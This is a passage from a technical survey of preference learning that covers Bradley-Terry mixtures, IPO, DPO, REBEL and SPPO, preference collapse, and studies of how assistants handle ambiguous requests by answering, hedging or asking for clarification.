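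Pairwise comparisons can sometimes identify a mixture. *Identifiability* means that only one set of parameters could have produced the observed probabilities. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes strict identifiability, which must hold for every possible mixture, from *generic* identifiability, which can fail for a vanishing fraction of them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, proved that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry groups is generically identifiable from pairs alone if there are at least five items.

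The populations that want −1 and +1 are among the exceptions. Weights of +5 and −5 produce the same even split of votes as +1 and −1, so pairwise comparisons cannot be used to tell how divided the users are. The proof also assumes that the exact vote shares are known. Two groups that are almost mirror images could be identified in principle, but presumably only with a lot of data.

A ranking helps because it ties several judgements to one person, and separate comparisons help in the same way if they are known to come from the same person. In the divided population, everyone who prefers left to middle also prefers middle to right, while in the indifferent population only a third of those who prefer left to middle do.

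### Variational preference learning

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use exactly this information. One network, the encoder, reads a handful of comparisons by one user and outputs a probability distribution over a vector $z$, which stands for whatever makes that user different. A second network scores an outcome using both the outcome and $z$. For a user with answers $D$ who preferred $a$ to $b$, training maximises

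$$E_{z\sim q(z\mid D)}\big[\log\sigma(r(a,z)-r(b,z))\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards correct predictions of the user's choices. The second penalises moving the encoder's distribution $q$ away from a fixed starting distribution $p$, which discourages the encoder from memorising individuals. The policy also receives $z$, so once a new user has answered a few questions, the robot can act on the inferred vector. No one has to define the groups or say which group a user belongs to.

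Comparisons don't determine the scale of a reward, so the learned rewards can be far larger for some users than for others, which makes it hard to train one policy for everybody. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each outcome's reward with the average probability that the inferred user would prefer that outcome to others in the data. This is a Borda count for one person, and it avoids the problem described earlier because it doesn't mix people whose tastes conflict.

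The robot experiments, all with simulated robots and simulated users, offer some of the few direct observations of what a policy does when a single Bradley-Terry reward is learned from users with different aims. In a maze where users wanted different goals, the policy settled on a goal that suited none of them. Poddar and colleagues attribute this to a reward that averaged the two modes, and compare it to mode averaging in robots that imitate demonstrations. A flat stretch of reward between the goals, like the one in the calculation above, could have the same effect, because small errors in the fit would then determine where the agent went.

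By contrast, a robot arm that had to put a box in one of two places chose between them at random under a single reward, although it could move continuously and so could have put the box in the middle. The random choice would satisfy half the users. Training on a fixed set of recorded movements may also have kept the policy near places that appeared in the recordings. When one group of users was larger, the single reward favoured the majority, as it does with assistants.

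The team also tested language reward models, again with artificial users, each of whom judged replies by one criterion, such as helpfulness or honesty. With two types of user and the small language model GPT-2, the new method predicted 74.8% of choices correctly, compared with 49.8% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The Bradley-Terry model could hardly have done better, because the team had removed the pairs on which the two types agreed, and on the remaining pairs any single score that matches one type's choice is wrong for the other. With four types, whose preferences could overlap, the gap was smaller, at 61.5% against 53.5%.

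The method needs several comparisons from each user, two to eight in the language tests, drawn from a fixed set of questions. It kept its advantage over Bradley-Terry when a quarter of a user's answers were flipped. With half of them flipped, the answers carried no information and the method did no better than Bradley-Terry. In the robot tasks, it performed equally well with half as many questions when the most informative ones were chosen.

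Later results are less favourable. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the encoder's output can stop depending on the user, a failure called *posterior collapse*. The scoring network can explain many choices from the replies alone, and ignoring $z$ reduces the penalty term to zero. The model then has a single reward for everyone. With four types of user, this happened at all three penalty strengths they tried, for both of the Llama-3 models they used. Accuracy was about 57%, the same as for Bradley-Terry.

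Even when the encoder did not collapse, it barely improved on Bradley-Terry. With two types of user and a well-chosen penalty, 88% of the encoder's dimensions still varied between users, yet accuracy was 62.4%, against 62.3% for Bradley-Terry. Kim and Kim's version of the data must have included many pairs on which the two types agreed, because otherwise a single reward would have scored near 50%. Knowing the user helps less on such pairs.

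Their remedy uses the same mirror image that makes pairwise data fail. For each user, they invent an opposite who reverses every choice, and they train the encoder to give the two users opposite vectors, which it can't do if it ignores its input. Together with two changes to the networks, this prevented collapse in every setting they tested and raised accuracy with four types to between 61.5% and 62.5%.

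### MiCRo and the claim of irreducible error

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, try to recover groups from ordinary comparisons without knowing who made each comparison. Their first stage trains several Bradley-Terry rewards at once, plus a *router* that weights each reward based on the prompt. The predicted chance that one reply beats another is the weighted average of the chances under each reward.

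The second stage adds context, such as an instruction from the user, and adjusts the router with a few more comparisons. It multiplies each reward's weight by $e^{-L/\tau}$, where $L$ is that reward's loss on the observed choice and $\tau$ controls how much the weights change, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If two rewards start with equal weights and gave the observed choice probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their new weights at $\tau=1$ are 0.75 and 0.25. The router learns to predict these weights from the context, so it can handle new contexts without new comparisons.

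Shen and colleagues report that the first stage beat their baselines on tests with several criteria, and that the full method matched fully supervised methods. In their HelpSteer2 tests, the groups were rating criteria such as helpfulness and verbosity rather than groups of people, and the ratings had already been combined across raters. The training set left out pairs on which all the criteria agreed. The first stage learns only from separate pairs, so it can miss groups with exactly opposite preferences unless the groups' shares differ from prompt to prompt.

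A theorem motivates the method by showing that a single Bradley-Terry model has an "irreducible error" on mixed groups, however flexible its reward function. The bound on the model's loss has an entropy term and a term that grows with the variance of the choice probabilities between groups.

Suppose two equal groups compare the same pair of replies, and one group prefers the first reply with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. A single Bradley-Terry model predicts 0.5 and has a cross-entropy of 0.69, whereas a model given the chooser's group would have a cross-entropy of 0.33. But a mixture model that represented both groups perfectly would also predict 0.5, with the same loss of 0.69, until it had information about who was choosing. The variance term is the extra loss that any model incurs without that information. The second stage of MiCRo can lower the loss because it adds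 new information.

The Bradley-Terry form itself adds error in some cases. In a counterexample by Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of raters preferred a to b and 90% preferred b to c. Bradley-Terry scores that match both figures imply that 93% prefer a to c, but the true share is 60%. A mixture can match all three figures. In the mirror-image case, equal scores reproduce every vote share exactly, so a mixture without further information fits the pairs no better.

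The theorem also doesn't predict a blended output. It concerns how well a reward model predicts choices and doesn't establish which answer scores highest. In a blog post, ElFadeel (2024) cites it to support a popular version of the averaging claim. He writes that if half the raters like detailed technical answers and half like short accessible ones, the model will produce medium-length, moderately technical answers that neither group wants. The medium answer can tie with the others or win, as in the earlier examples of three answers and three summaries, depending on how the raters choose and which answers they compare.

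## Squared-error preference training applied directly to a language model

If squared error on conflicting votes could make a language model blend two answers, the effect would most likely appear in a method that applies squared error to the model itself, without a reward model. *Identity preference optimisation* (IPO) is such a method. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as an alternative to *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which also trains the language model directly on comparisons but uses the logistic loss of the Bradley-Terry model.

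### The IPO loss

Take a pair of responses to one prompt, and let $y_w$ be the one a person preferred and $y_l$ the other. IPO computes the difference between their log-probability ratios,

$$h(y_w,y_l)=\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. If this gap is 0, the odds between the two responses are the same as in the reference model. If it is 1, training has multiplied the odds in favour of $y_w$ by $e$, or about 2.7. The loss is

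$$\left(h(y_w,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

and a larger $\tau$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model. At $\tau=0.1$ the target is 5, so a perfect fit multiplies the odds by about 148.

Now suppose that many people judge the same pair and a share $p$ prefers the first response. Their votes set a target of $+1/(2\tau)$ for the first response's gap over the second, and the other votes set a target of $-1/(2\tau)$. Squared error leads to the average,

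$$\frac{p}{2\tau}-\frac{1-p}{2\tau}=\frac{p-\tfrac12}{\tau}.$$

With an even split, the targets of +5 and −5 average to 0, just as left and right did for the driver. But a gap of 0 leaves the odds unchanged, so if the reference model gave a detailed answer three times as often as a short one, the trained model still does. Averaging doesn't produce a medium-length answer, because it changes only how often the model gives each text. With $p=0.6$, the gap is 1, so a model that started with equal odds gives the majority's response 73% of the time after training.

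### The same votes through a reward model

The more familiar route first fits a Bradley-Terry reward model and then uses reinforcement learning to maximise the average reward, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. The best policy for this objective is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

If 60% of people prefer the first response, the fitted difference in reward is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.405. Dividing by $\beta=0.1$ gives a gap of 4.05, and the policy gives the majority's response 98% of the time. Azar and colleagues show that DPO has the same ideal solution as this procedure whenever a best-fitting reward exists, even if people's votes don't follow the Bradley-Terry model.

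The table gives the first response's share of the replies, starting from equal odds:

| People who prefer it | IPO, $\tau=0.1$ | Reward model, $\beta=0.1$ | Reward model, $\beta=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 73% | 98% | 73% |
| 70% | 88% | 99.98% | 89% |
| 90% | 98.2% | Almost 100% | 99.6% |
| 100% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |

The last column shows that $\tau$ and $\beta$ are not on the same scale. When votes are nearly even, $\ln(p/(1-p))$ is about four times $p-\tfrac12$, so $\beta$ has to be four times $\tau$ for the two methods to shift the model by the same amount. The gap between 73% and 98% is therefore mostly due to this difference in scale, and IPO would also give 98% if $\tau$ were set to 0.025.

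The methods still differ when votes are nearly unanimous. As votes approach unanimity, the fitted reward difference grows without limit, while IPO's gap can't exceed $1/(2\tau)$. Azar and colleagues designed IPO for this case. With a unanimous vote, DPO's ideal policy never gives the losing response, however large the penalty for leaving the reference model. Small samples make this worse, because they often look unanimous when the population isn't. If 80% of people prefer a response, three voters chosen at random will all prefer it about half the time.

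### Preference collapse

The jump from 60% of the votes to 98% of the replies is an example of *preference collapse*. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this term for training that virtually disregards minority preferences, and an appendix traces one form of it to a small $\beta$. Even with a perfect reward model, $\beta=0.1$ turns a majority of more than 70% into more than 99% of the replies. At $\beta=1$ and equal starting odds, a 60:40 vote would give 60:40 replies.

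Their main argument, however, is about the reference model. At $\beta=1$, the trained policy's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the odds that people's preferences imply. If the reference model gives one response 99 times as often as the other and people are evenly divided, the policy does too. IPO has the same weakness, since evenly divided preferences leave the reference model's odds unchanged.

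Xiao and colleagues looked for such imbalances in two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. When they generated two replies to the same prompt, the reference model often gave one reply nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suggest that reply length may be the cause, because a long reply usually has a much lower probability than a short one.

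But these are probabilities of exact wordings. A model can often give a long answer while almost never using any particular wording of it, because there are so many ways to word it. So one text being much more probable than another doesn't show that the model rarely expresses the second text's opinion.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty for leaving the reference model with a bonus for variety. The policy maximises the average of $r(y)-\log\pi(y)$, and the second term averages to the policy's entropy. The best policy is then

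$$\pi(y)=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(y')}},$$

which gives the two responses 60% and 40% whatever the reference model preferred. They found this bonus by working backwards. They required the best policy to have these proportions and solved the differential equation that the penalty must then satisfy. The only solutions are $-\log\pi$ plus terms that don't affect the optimum.

OPT-1.3B trained with the corrected objective produced text with a *perplexity* (a measure of how unnatural the text is) of 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard training. Without the reference model, little prevents the policy from producing nonsense that happens to get a reasonable score from the reward model. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the variety bonus only to replies whose probability under the reference model exceeds a threshold, and keep the usual penalty for the rest.

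With this version, Llama-2-7B's relative probabilities for pairs of replies came closer to the reward model's preferences. At $\beta=1$, the average divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57. Replies also became more than twice as long, and the measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method rewards variety. Because the target was the reward model, the experiment doesn't show how well the replies matched people's preferences.

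Xiao and colleagues qualify the argument about $\beta$. Reward models usually overfit their training data, so their preferences can be more extreme than people's. Choosing $\beta$ can correct for this, in which case $\beta$ itself contributes relatively little to collapse.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes collapse to having no penalty at all. The policy then always gives the reply with the highest reward, even if only 51% of people prefer it. On this account the penalty protects minority preferences, whereas Xiao and colleagues blame it for introducing the reference model's bias. The formula for the best policy supports both claims, since a larger $\beta$ reduces the majority's advantage but also gives the reference model more weight.

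It is also debatable whether 60:40 is the right goal. As with the driver's two buttons, choosing at random in those proportions satisfies fewer users (52%) than always following the majority (60%), although it still sometimes gives the minority's response. If the 40% made a mistake, matching the vote reproduces it. Xiao and colleagues ask for matching only on questions of opinion or taste that have no single correct answer.

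### Three answers and a 60:40 split

If the earlier request with two readings has the same 60:40 split, answer A suits 60% of users and answer B suits the other 40%. Everyone's second choice is C, which addresses both readings. If people vote according to these rankings, A beats B, A beats C, and C beats B, each by 60:40.

At $\tau=0.1$, IPO would give each of these pairs a gap of 1 if it could fit them separately. It can't, because A's gap over B must equal A's gap over C plus C's gap over B. Call each of the two smaller gaps $g$. When all pairs are equally common, the best fit minimises

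$$2(g-1)^2+(2g-1)^2,$$

which gives $g=2/3$. A is therefore $e^{2/3}$, or 1.95, times as likely as C, and C is 1.95 times as likely as B. From a reference model that gives all three equally often, the ideal policy gives A 56% of the time, C 29% and B 15%.

IPO does not favour C for being everyone's second choice. C loses to A as often as it beats B, so it wins half its comparisons on average, and IPO uses only that average. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as ordinary reward maximisation in which the reward is a response's average win rate, which is in effect a Borda count. C's quality makes no difference, as with the even split.

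If C is useless, 29% of replies satisfy nobody, but training did not create this answer and reduced its share from 33%. Using a reward model with $\beta=0.1$ reduces it much further. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores then give 93% to A, 6% to C and 0.4% to B. With $\beta=0.4$, the result is almost the same as IPO's.

The shares also depend on which responses people compare. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study IPO when each comparison pairs two independently drawn responses. If four fifths of the draws are B and the rest are split equally between A and C, their formula gives A 46% and C 38% in this example, so A still comes first. They prove that sampling cannot change the order when preferences are at least as strong between responses further apart in the ranking as between closer ones, which holds here. For other sets of preferences, no fixed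 way of sampling guarantees that a response that a majority prefers to each of the others will end up the most likely.

### REBEL and SPPO

Other methods also apply squared error to log-probability ratios but use different targets. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, regress the gap between two responses on the difference between their rewards. The loss is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_t(y')}\right)-\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\right)^2,$$

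where $\pi_t$ is the policy from the previous round and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If the fit is perfect, each round multiplies a response's probability by $e^{\eta r(y)}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Here the reward model has already averaged over people, so how REBEL treats C depends on what that model learned. If it learned average ratings from users who give their own answer a 5 and the opposite answer a 1, A averages 3.4 and B 2.6. With equal starting odds and $\eta=1$, one round gives C 56% of the replies if everyone rates it 4, but 15% if everyone rates it 2.

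*Self-play preference optimisation* (SPPO), from *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), uses win rates instead. In each round, the policy generates several responses, and an existing preference model judges them. *S-SPPO* (2026) describes the regression target as the empirical win rate, with the update depending on how far that rate is from one half. In the first round of the three-answer example, C's win rate is exactly one half, so SPPO pushes C's probability neither up nor down. *S-SPPO* also accounts for how similar in meaning the winning and losing responses are.

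Like IPO, REBEL and SPPO average numbers, not texts. Their published results mainly measure general quality. Gao and colleagues report that REBEL did better than DPO and several other methods on a summarisation task. SPPO raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4-Turbo to 38.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test of instruction following. Such scores don't measure what happens to a minority's preferred reply.

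### Training in repeated rounds

A developer can also run IPO repeatedly, using the latest policy as the new reference model. In the two-answer case with $\tau=0.1$, each round adds 1 to the gap, so the majority's response gets 73% after the first round, 88% after the second, 95% after the third and 98% after the fourth. The reward-model method reached 98% in a single step. If the population is evenly divided, the odds still don't change.

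Chen and colleagues prove that this collapse occurs whenever preferences form a consistent ranking of the kind described above, with a strict difference between neighbouring responses. Fully replacing the reference model each time eventually gives the top response all the probability. Keeping part of the original reference limits the collapse. If each new reference is an equal blend of the original and new models' log-probabilities, the gap in the 60:40 example levels off at 2, which gives the preferred response a probability of 88%.

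Preferences can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Disagreement between people can produce such a cycle even if each person ranks the responses consistently. Chen and colleagues show that repeated IPO can then shift probability from one response to the next without settling. Smaller updates, a fixed reference model and comparisons drawn from a fixed source all make training more stable.

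They tested the theory on ratings from HelpSteer, with four replies per prompt. For each pair of replies, they picked a rating criterion at random and turned the difference in ratings into a probability that one reply beats the other. This produced 4,924 consistent rankings and 118 cycles. Over 3,000 rounds, stronger updates or a reference model that followed the policy more closely generally led to more collapse in the rankings and larger oscillations in the cycles. The conflicts were between criteria rather than people. They computed each round from IPO's formula without training a language model.

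### From ideal solutions to trained networks

The IPO percentages assume that the training data contain the true vote shares and that the policy can set each response's probability freely. Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible actions, whose probabilities they could adjust directly, and left language models to future work.

Real datasets often contain only one vote per pair. The observed share is then 0 or 1, and a network that memorised each vote would give the winner 99.3% at $\tau=0.1$, not 73%. Conflicting votes can offset each other only if the network, like a reward model, treats similar prompts and replies alike.

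A second complication is that the loss depends only on the ratio between two responses' probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO therefore does not keep each response's probability near its original value. Both can fall while their ratio stays on target, and the lost probability must go to other responses. Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses, in which people compare only the first two. Every policy with the right ratio between those two minimises the loss, whatever probability it gives the third. If the third were a blend of the others, the loss would neither encourage nor prevent it, and its probability would depend on how the network generalised.

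A low loss doesn't guarantee that the preferred response is the likelier one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO can fit a comparison perfectly and still leave the rejected response more likely, if the reference model gave it a high enough probability relative to the preferred one. At $\tau=0.1$, the reference model's odds in favour of the rejected response must exceed 148 to 1, which a large difference in length could easily produce. With a 60:40 vote and the ideal gap of 1, odds of 3 to 1 are enough.

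*RE-PO* (2025) tests DPO on the MultiPref comparisons, which come from 227 annotators who really disagree. DPO's loss is logistic, not squared. The paper's new method estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives less weight to those with low estimates. This raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B, and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B.

The method identified most annotators as reliable and gave less weight to a sizeable group of others. This was an improvement if some of them were careless, but people with unusual and consistent tastes could look just as unreliable. AlpacaEval can't distinguish these explanations because it measures overall quality, not whether different groups get the replies they want. It also doesn't test for averaged output. Testing for that would require training a model with IPO, REBEL or SPPO on preferences from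 two groups known to want different replies, then checking whether the model's replies matched what one group wanted, what the other wanted, or neither.

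## What assistants do with ambiguous requests

Several studies have similarly tested finished assistants by giving them ambiguous requests and recording the replies. The researchers seldom know which preferences the developers trained on, so they can't show which loss led an assistant to answer, hedge or ask for clarification, only how often it does each.

### Four replies to one request

"Pretend you are a postgresql server", the HelpSteer2 prompt that divided raters, could be asking for a description in character or for a simulation that responds to database commands. An assistant can reply in four ways:

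| Reply | Example | Whom it satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to one reading | Introduces itself as a server and describes its strengths | Users who wanted a description |
| Answer covering both | Introduces itself in a sentence, then shows a command prompt | Most users, if it does both well |
| Clarifying question | Asks whether the user wants to type commands or hear a description | Nobody yet, but everybody after one more turn |
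| Incoherent blend | Shows a command prompt, then answers every command with a speech about its reliability | Nobody |

Only a blend of the two readings is an averaged output. An answer that covers both readings may be a compromise, whether good or bad.

Real replies do not always fit one row. One of the HelpSteer2 replies shows the command prompt and adds "Now what?", which no database would print, though the user can still type a command. A reply can also mention several readings but answer only one. *What Did They Mean?* (2026), a study of how GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash interpret ambiguous social situations, therefore counts a reply as preserving the ambiguity only if its advice doesn't assume one reading. A reply that listed two explanations for a friend's silence and then recommended an apology would not count.

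### How often assistants answer, hedge or ask

Three studies have measured the mix on short questions. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) removed the subject from 142 factual questions, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?", and tested five models with published weights, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) used 575 search queries with several valid answers, such as who played Annie, which depends on the film version. It tested ten older models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

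Ellinger and Groh (2025) wrote 227 short conversations in five languages for *It Depends*. A typical one mentions a helicopter, an owl and a drum, and then the user asks, "Why can it fly?"

| Study and models | Answers outright | Hedges | Asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadi and colleagues, five models pooled | About 52% | About 15% | 33.7% |
| Su and Cardie, ten models | 80–95% | – | At most about 5% |
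| Ellinger and Groh, GPT-4o | About 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Ellinger and Groh, Qwen3-32B | About 51% | 41% | 8% |

The rates of asking clarifying questions differ partly because the requests differ. A question about an unnamed chief's tribe can only be answered by guessing, whereas any of the actresses who played Annie is a reasonable answer to a question about who played her. The five models in the top row are also mostly newer, and they were instructed to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged questions.

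When the models in that study guessed the missing subject of a question, 52.0% of their answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% when the question included the subject. Users got little warning from the wording, since the models hedged 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of those to complete ones. In only 5.7% of all their answers to incomplete questions did the models name the subject they had assumed or note that something was missing.

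Some of the outright answers in Ellinger and Groh's study explain both how helicopters fly and how owls fly. In English, 81% of GPT-4o's replies asked for clarification, hedged or covered both meanings. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did so in fewer than 13% of its replies in every language. When the user also asked for simple language, the share of outright answers rose from 78% to 97%, averaged over all models and languages.

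None of the three studies has a separate category for incoherent blends. If a model answered that the helicopter and the owl both fly by flapping their rotors, Ellinger and Groh's scoring would count this as correct because it mentions both. Sadi and colleagues would count a blend as an ordinary wrong answer. The rates show that assistants usually commit to an answer, but not that they never blend answers. Short factual answers also give a model few opportunities to blend.

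Missing the ambiguity explains only some of the outright answers. When Su and Cardie asked the models directly whether questions were ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But most also called many clear questions ambiguous, so part of this success came from a general tendency to say yes.

Agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, also tend to proceed without asking. According to *Ambig-SWE* (2025), coding agents almost never ask about incomplete task descriptions unless their instructions tell them to. With moderate encouragement, Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached 84% accuracy in deciding when to ask, but Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any instructions. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) found that most assistants, especially smaller ones, ask too few questions as a conversation goes on.

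In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 48 tasks, leaving each task's goal, context or constraints vague or unstated. When the constraints were unclear, the agents' completion rate was only 2.1 percentage points lower than with full instructions, but the share of runs that respected every constraint fell by 73 points. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because agents can't reliably obey constraints they haven't been told about.

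The same study paired each of five models with four *harnesses*, the software that manages a model's context and tools. How often the assistants asked for clarification varied more between harnesses than between models. An assistant's readiness to ask therefore depends on more than its preference training.

### How training can discourage questions

Annotators usually judge one reply at a time. A clarifying question contains no answer, so they may rate it below a complete answer that assumes one reading of the request. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that this is why assistants so rarely ask.

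A labelling error in Sadi and colleagues' study shows how easily such a bias can arise. Their scoring rules treated a request for missing information as an abstention, but the two raters marked many such requests as wrong answers, including all 19 that both of them scored. The researchers found the problem in an audit and corrected 247 labels for requests and refusals.

Even when ratings are averaged in the same way, their timing can determine whether a policy asks a clarifying question or answers directly. Suppose a request has two equally likely readings, and users give 5 to an answer that fits their reading and 1 to the other. Either direct answer then averages 3. A clarifying question leads everyone to the right answer, but users take off half a point for the delay and rate the finished conversation 4.5. A policy that maximises the average rating therefore asks. If users instead rate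 the question by itself and give it 2, the policy answers directly.

Asking is sometimes worse than answering directly, though. If a share $p$ of users means the more common reading, the direct answer averages $5p+(1-p)=1+4p$. This exceeds the 4.5 for asking when $p$ is above 0.875, so the assistant should answer a 90:10 request directly.

Zhang, Knox and Choi's remedy is to rate replies by how the conversation turns out. For each question, they simulate $k$ users, who expect the answers $y_1,\dots,y_k$. If the assistant asks a clarifying question, each simulated user replies to it according to their own reading, and the assistant then gives that user an answer $\hat y_i$. The clarifying question's score is

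$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{EM}(\hat y_i,y_i),$$

where EM is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. A direct answer gets the same kind of score, except that every user receives the same $\hat y$. If the scores tie, the method prefers the direct answer, which avoids unnecessary questions. The higher-scoring reply becomes the preferred one in ordinary DPO training.

They tested small language models on 1,960 questions. F1 measures the overlap between the answers that the system gave and the answers that users expected, with 100 as a perfect match:

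| System | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, plus ratings from a single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, plus ratings from simulated later turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, using simulated later turns | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

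Ratings based on later turns produced more useful questions than the single-turn reward model did. However, this result only compares questions with other questions, so it doesn't show that single-turn ratings favour answers over questions.

For Llama-3-8B, asking a clarifying question raised F1 almost as much on unambiguous questions (from 31.2 to 42.9) as on ambiguous ones (from 19.2 to 31.7). This may be because GPT-4, which played the users, knew the expected answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still have hinted at it.

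Deciding when to ask was harder. With Llama-2-7B, the selective system's choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices made at the same rate.

Ordinary DPO can also change the mix of replies quickly if the preferred replies deal with the ambiguity. Ellinger and Groh trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,388 pairs, all about things that can fly, then tested it on other properties, such as being sweet or made of wood. Outright answers fell from 92% of replies to 4%. Of the replies after training, 60% were clarifying questions and 36% were hedges. The training may have overshot, since a model that so rarely answers such questions outright could be tiresome to use.

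Later studies focus more on the quality of the questions. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) counts irrelevant questions as well as incorrect assumptions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), people answered an assistant's questions about a reference image. The trained model more often asked what the picture should include, while the untrained one asked about details such as the colour of the lanterns.

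### How AI judges treat ambiguity

Developers also use language models as judges, to compare assistants and sometimes to label training data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues examined how such a judge scores replies to ambiguous prompts. Replies that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, and replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. The judge rated each reply separately, so differences in general quality between the two groups may account for some of the gap.

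They also looked at WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares assistants' replies to real user requests. They used their five-point reward model to find the 50 prompts most likely to divide people, and judged eight of these to be underspecified. In six of the eight, one assistant asked a clarifying question, and the judge preferred the other reply in five of those six. This sample is very small, and a judge choosing at random would have rejected the clarifying reply at least five times out of six 11% of the time.

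AI judges also tend to pick a winner when people disagree. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs that divided raters, 73.1% of the pairs on which they agreed, and 42.6% of the pairs that most raters had called a tie.

Training on such verdicts would probably produce fewer clarifying questions and more answers that cover several readings. Human ratings may have the same effect, since Ellinger and Groh cite earlier findings that annotators often favour long, catch-all answers to unclear requests. Training selects these answers because raters or judges score them highly. Each contains a usable answer for every reading it covers, though it can look like an average of what different users wanted.

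### Whether answers settle at a medium length

The claim about averaging is more plausible for properties that vary almost continuously, such as how long, warm, technical or cautious a reply is. ElFadeel's assertion about medium-length answers concerns one of these properties, but he gives no measurement. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains an assistant on raters split between short and detailed answers and then checks whether its replies are of intermediate length.

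*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) comes close, with 60 simulated raters who made 971 comparisons. One third wanted 20 to 35 words, one third wanted 60 to 90, and one third wanted technical answers of 40 to 60 words, so a medium-length answer would have been the technical group's first choice. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) simulated annotators who wanted either concise or informative answers, but the candidates were all either short replies from GPT-3.5 or fuller ones from GPT-4.

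There is no direct test, but the theory predicts that a language model trained to copy example replies written by people should still produce replies of both lengths, because it takes into account what it has already written.

When training maximises raters' average score, a medium length scores best only if people tolerate moderate deviations from their favourite length, as with the robot's position. The midpoint between two lengths also depends on how people perceive length. The two necklace answers from MultiPref had 53 and 356 words. Their midpoint is about 205 words if each extra word counts equally, but about 137 if each doubling counts equally.

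Comparisons can favour a medium length for a different reason. Suppose half the raters want 50 words and half want 200, and they compare replies of 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 words. Everyone prefers lengths closer to their favourite, with each doubling counting as one step. For someone who wants 200 words, 100 and 400 are then equally far off, so the result depends on which they prefer. Someone who wants 50 words has the same choice between 25 and 100. The table gives each reply's share of wins against the other four:

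| Length of reply | Everyone prefers 100 words to the more extreme miss | Everyone prefers the more extreme miss to 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| 25 words | 25% | 37.5% |
| 50 words | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 100 words | 75% | 50% |
| 200 words | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 400 words | 25% | 37.5% |

If raters prefer 100 words to the length further from the one they want, a reward model fitted to their comparisons scores 100 words highest, as long as neither group exceeds two thirds of the raters. Nobody ranks 100 words first, as ElFadeel predicts, but everybody ranks it second, so it is a compromise. If raters instead prefer the further length, everybody ranks 100 words third, and training favours 50 and 200 equally.

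If the reward model can only learn "longer is better" or "shorter is better", evenly split preferences cancel out, as they did for the robot's linear reward, and the trained model's answers stay roughly as long as they were before. That length may happen to be medium, so medium-length answers alone are not evidence of averaging.

In practice, training's effect on answer length looks more like extrapolation than averaging. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) trained models with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on summaries of Reddit posts. The trained models' answers were longer on average than both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. They were longer still with a smaller $\beta$, which lets the policy move further from the reference model.

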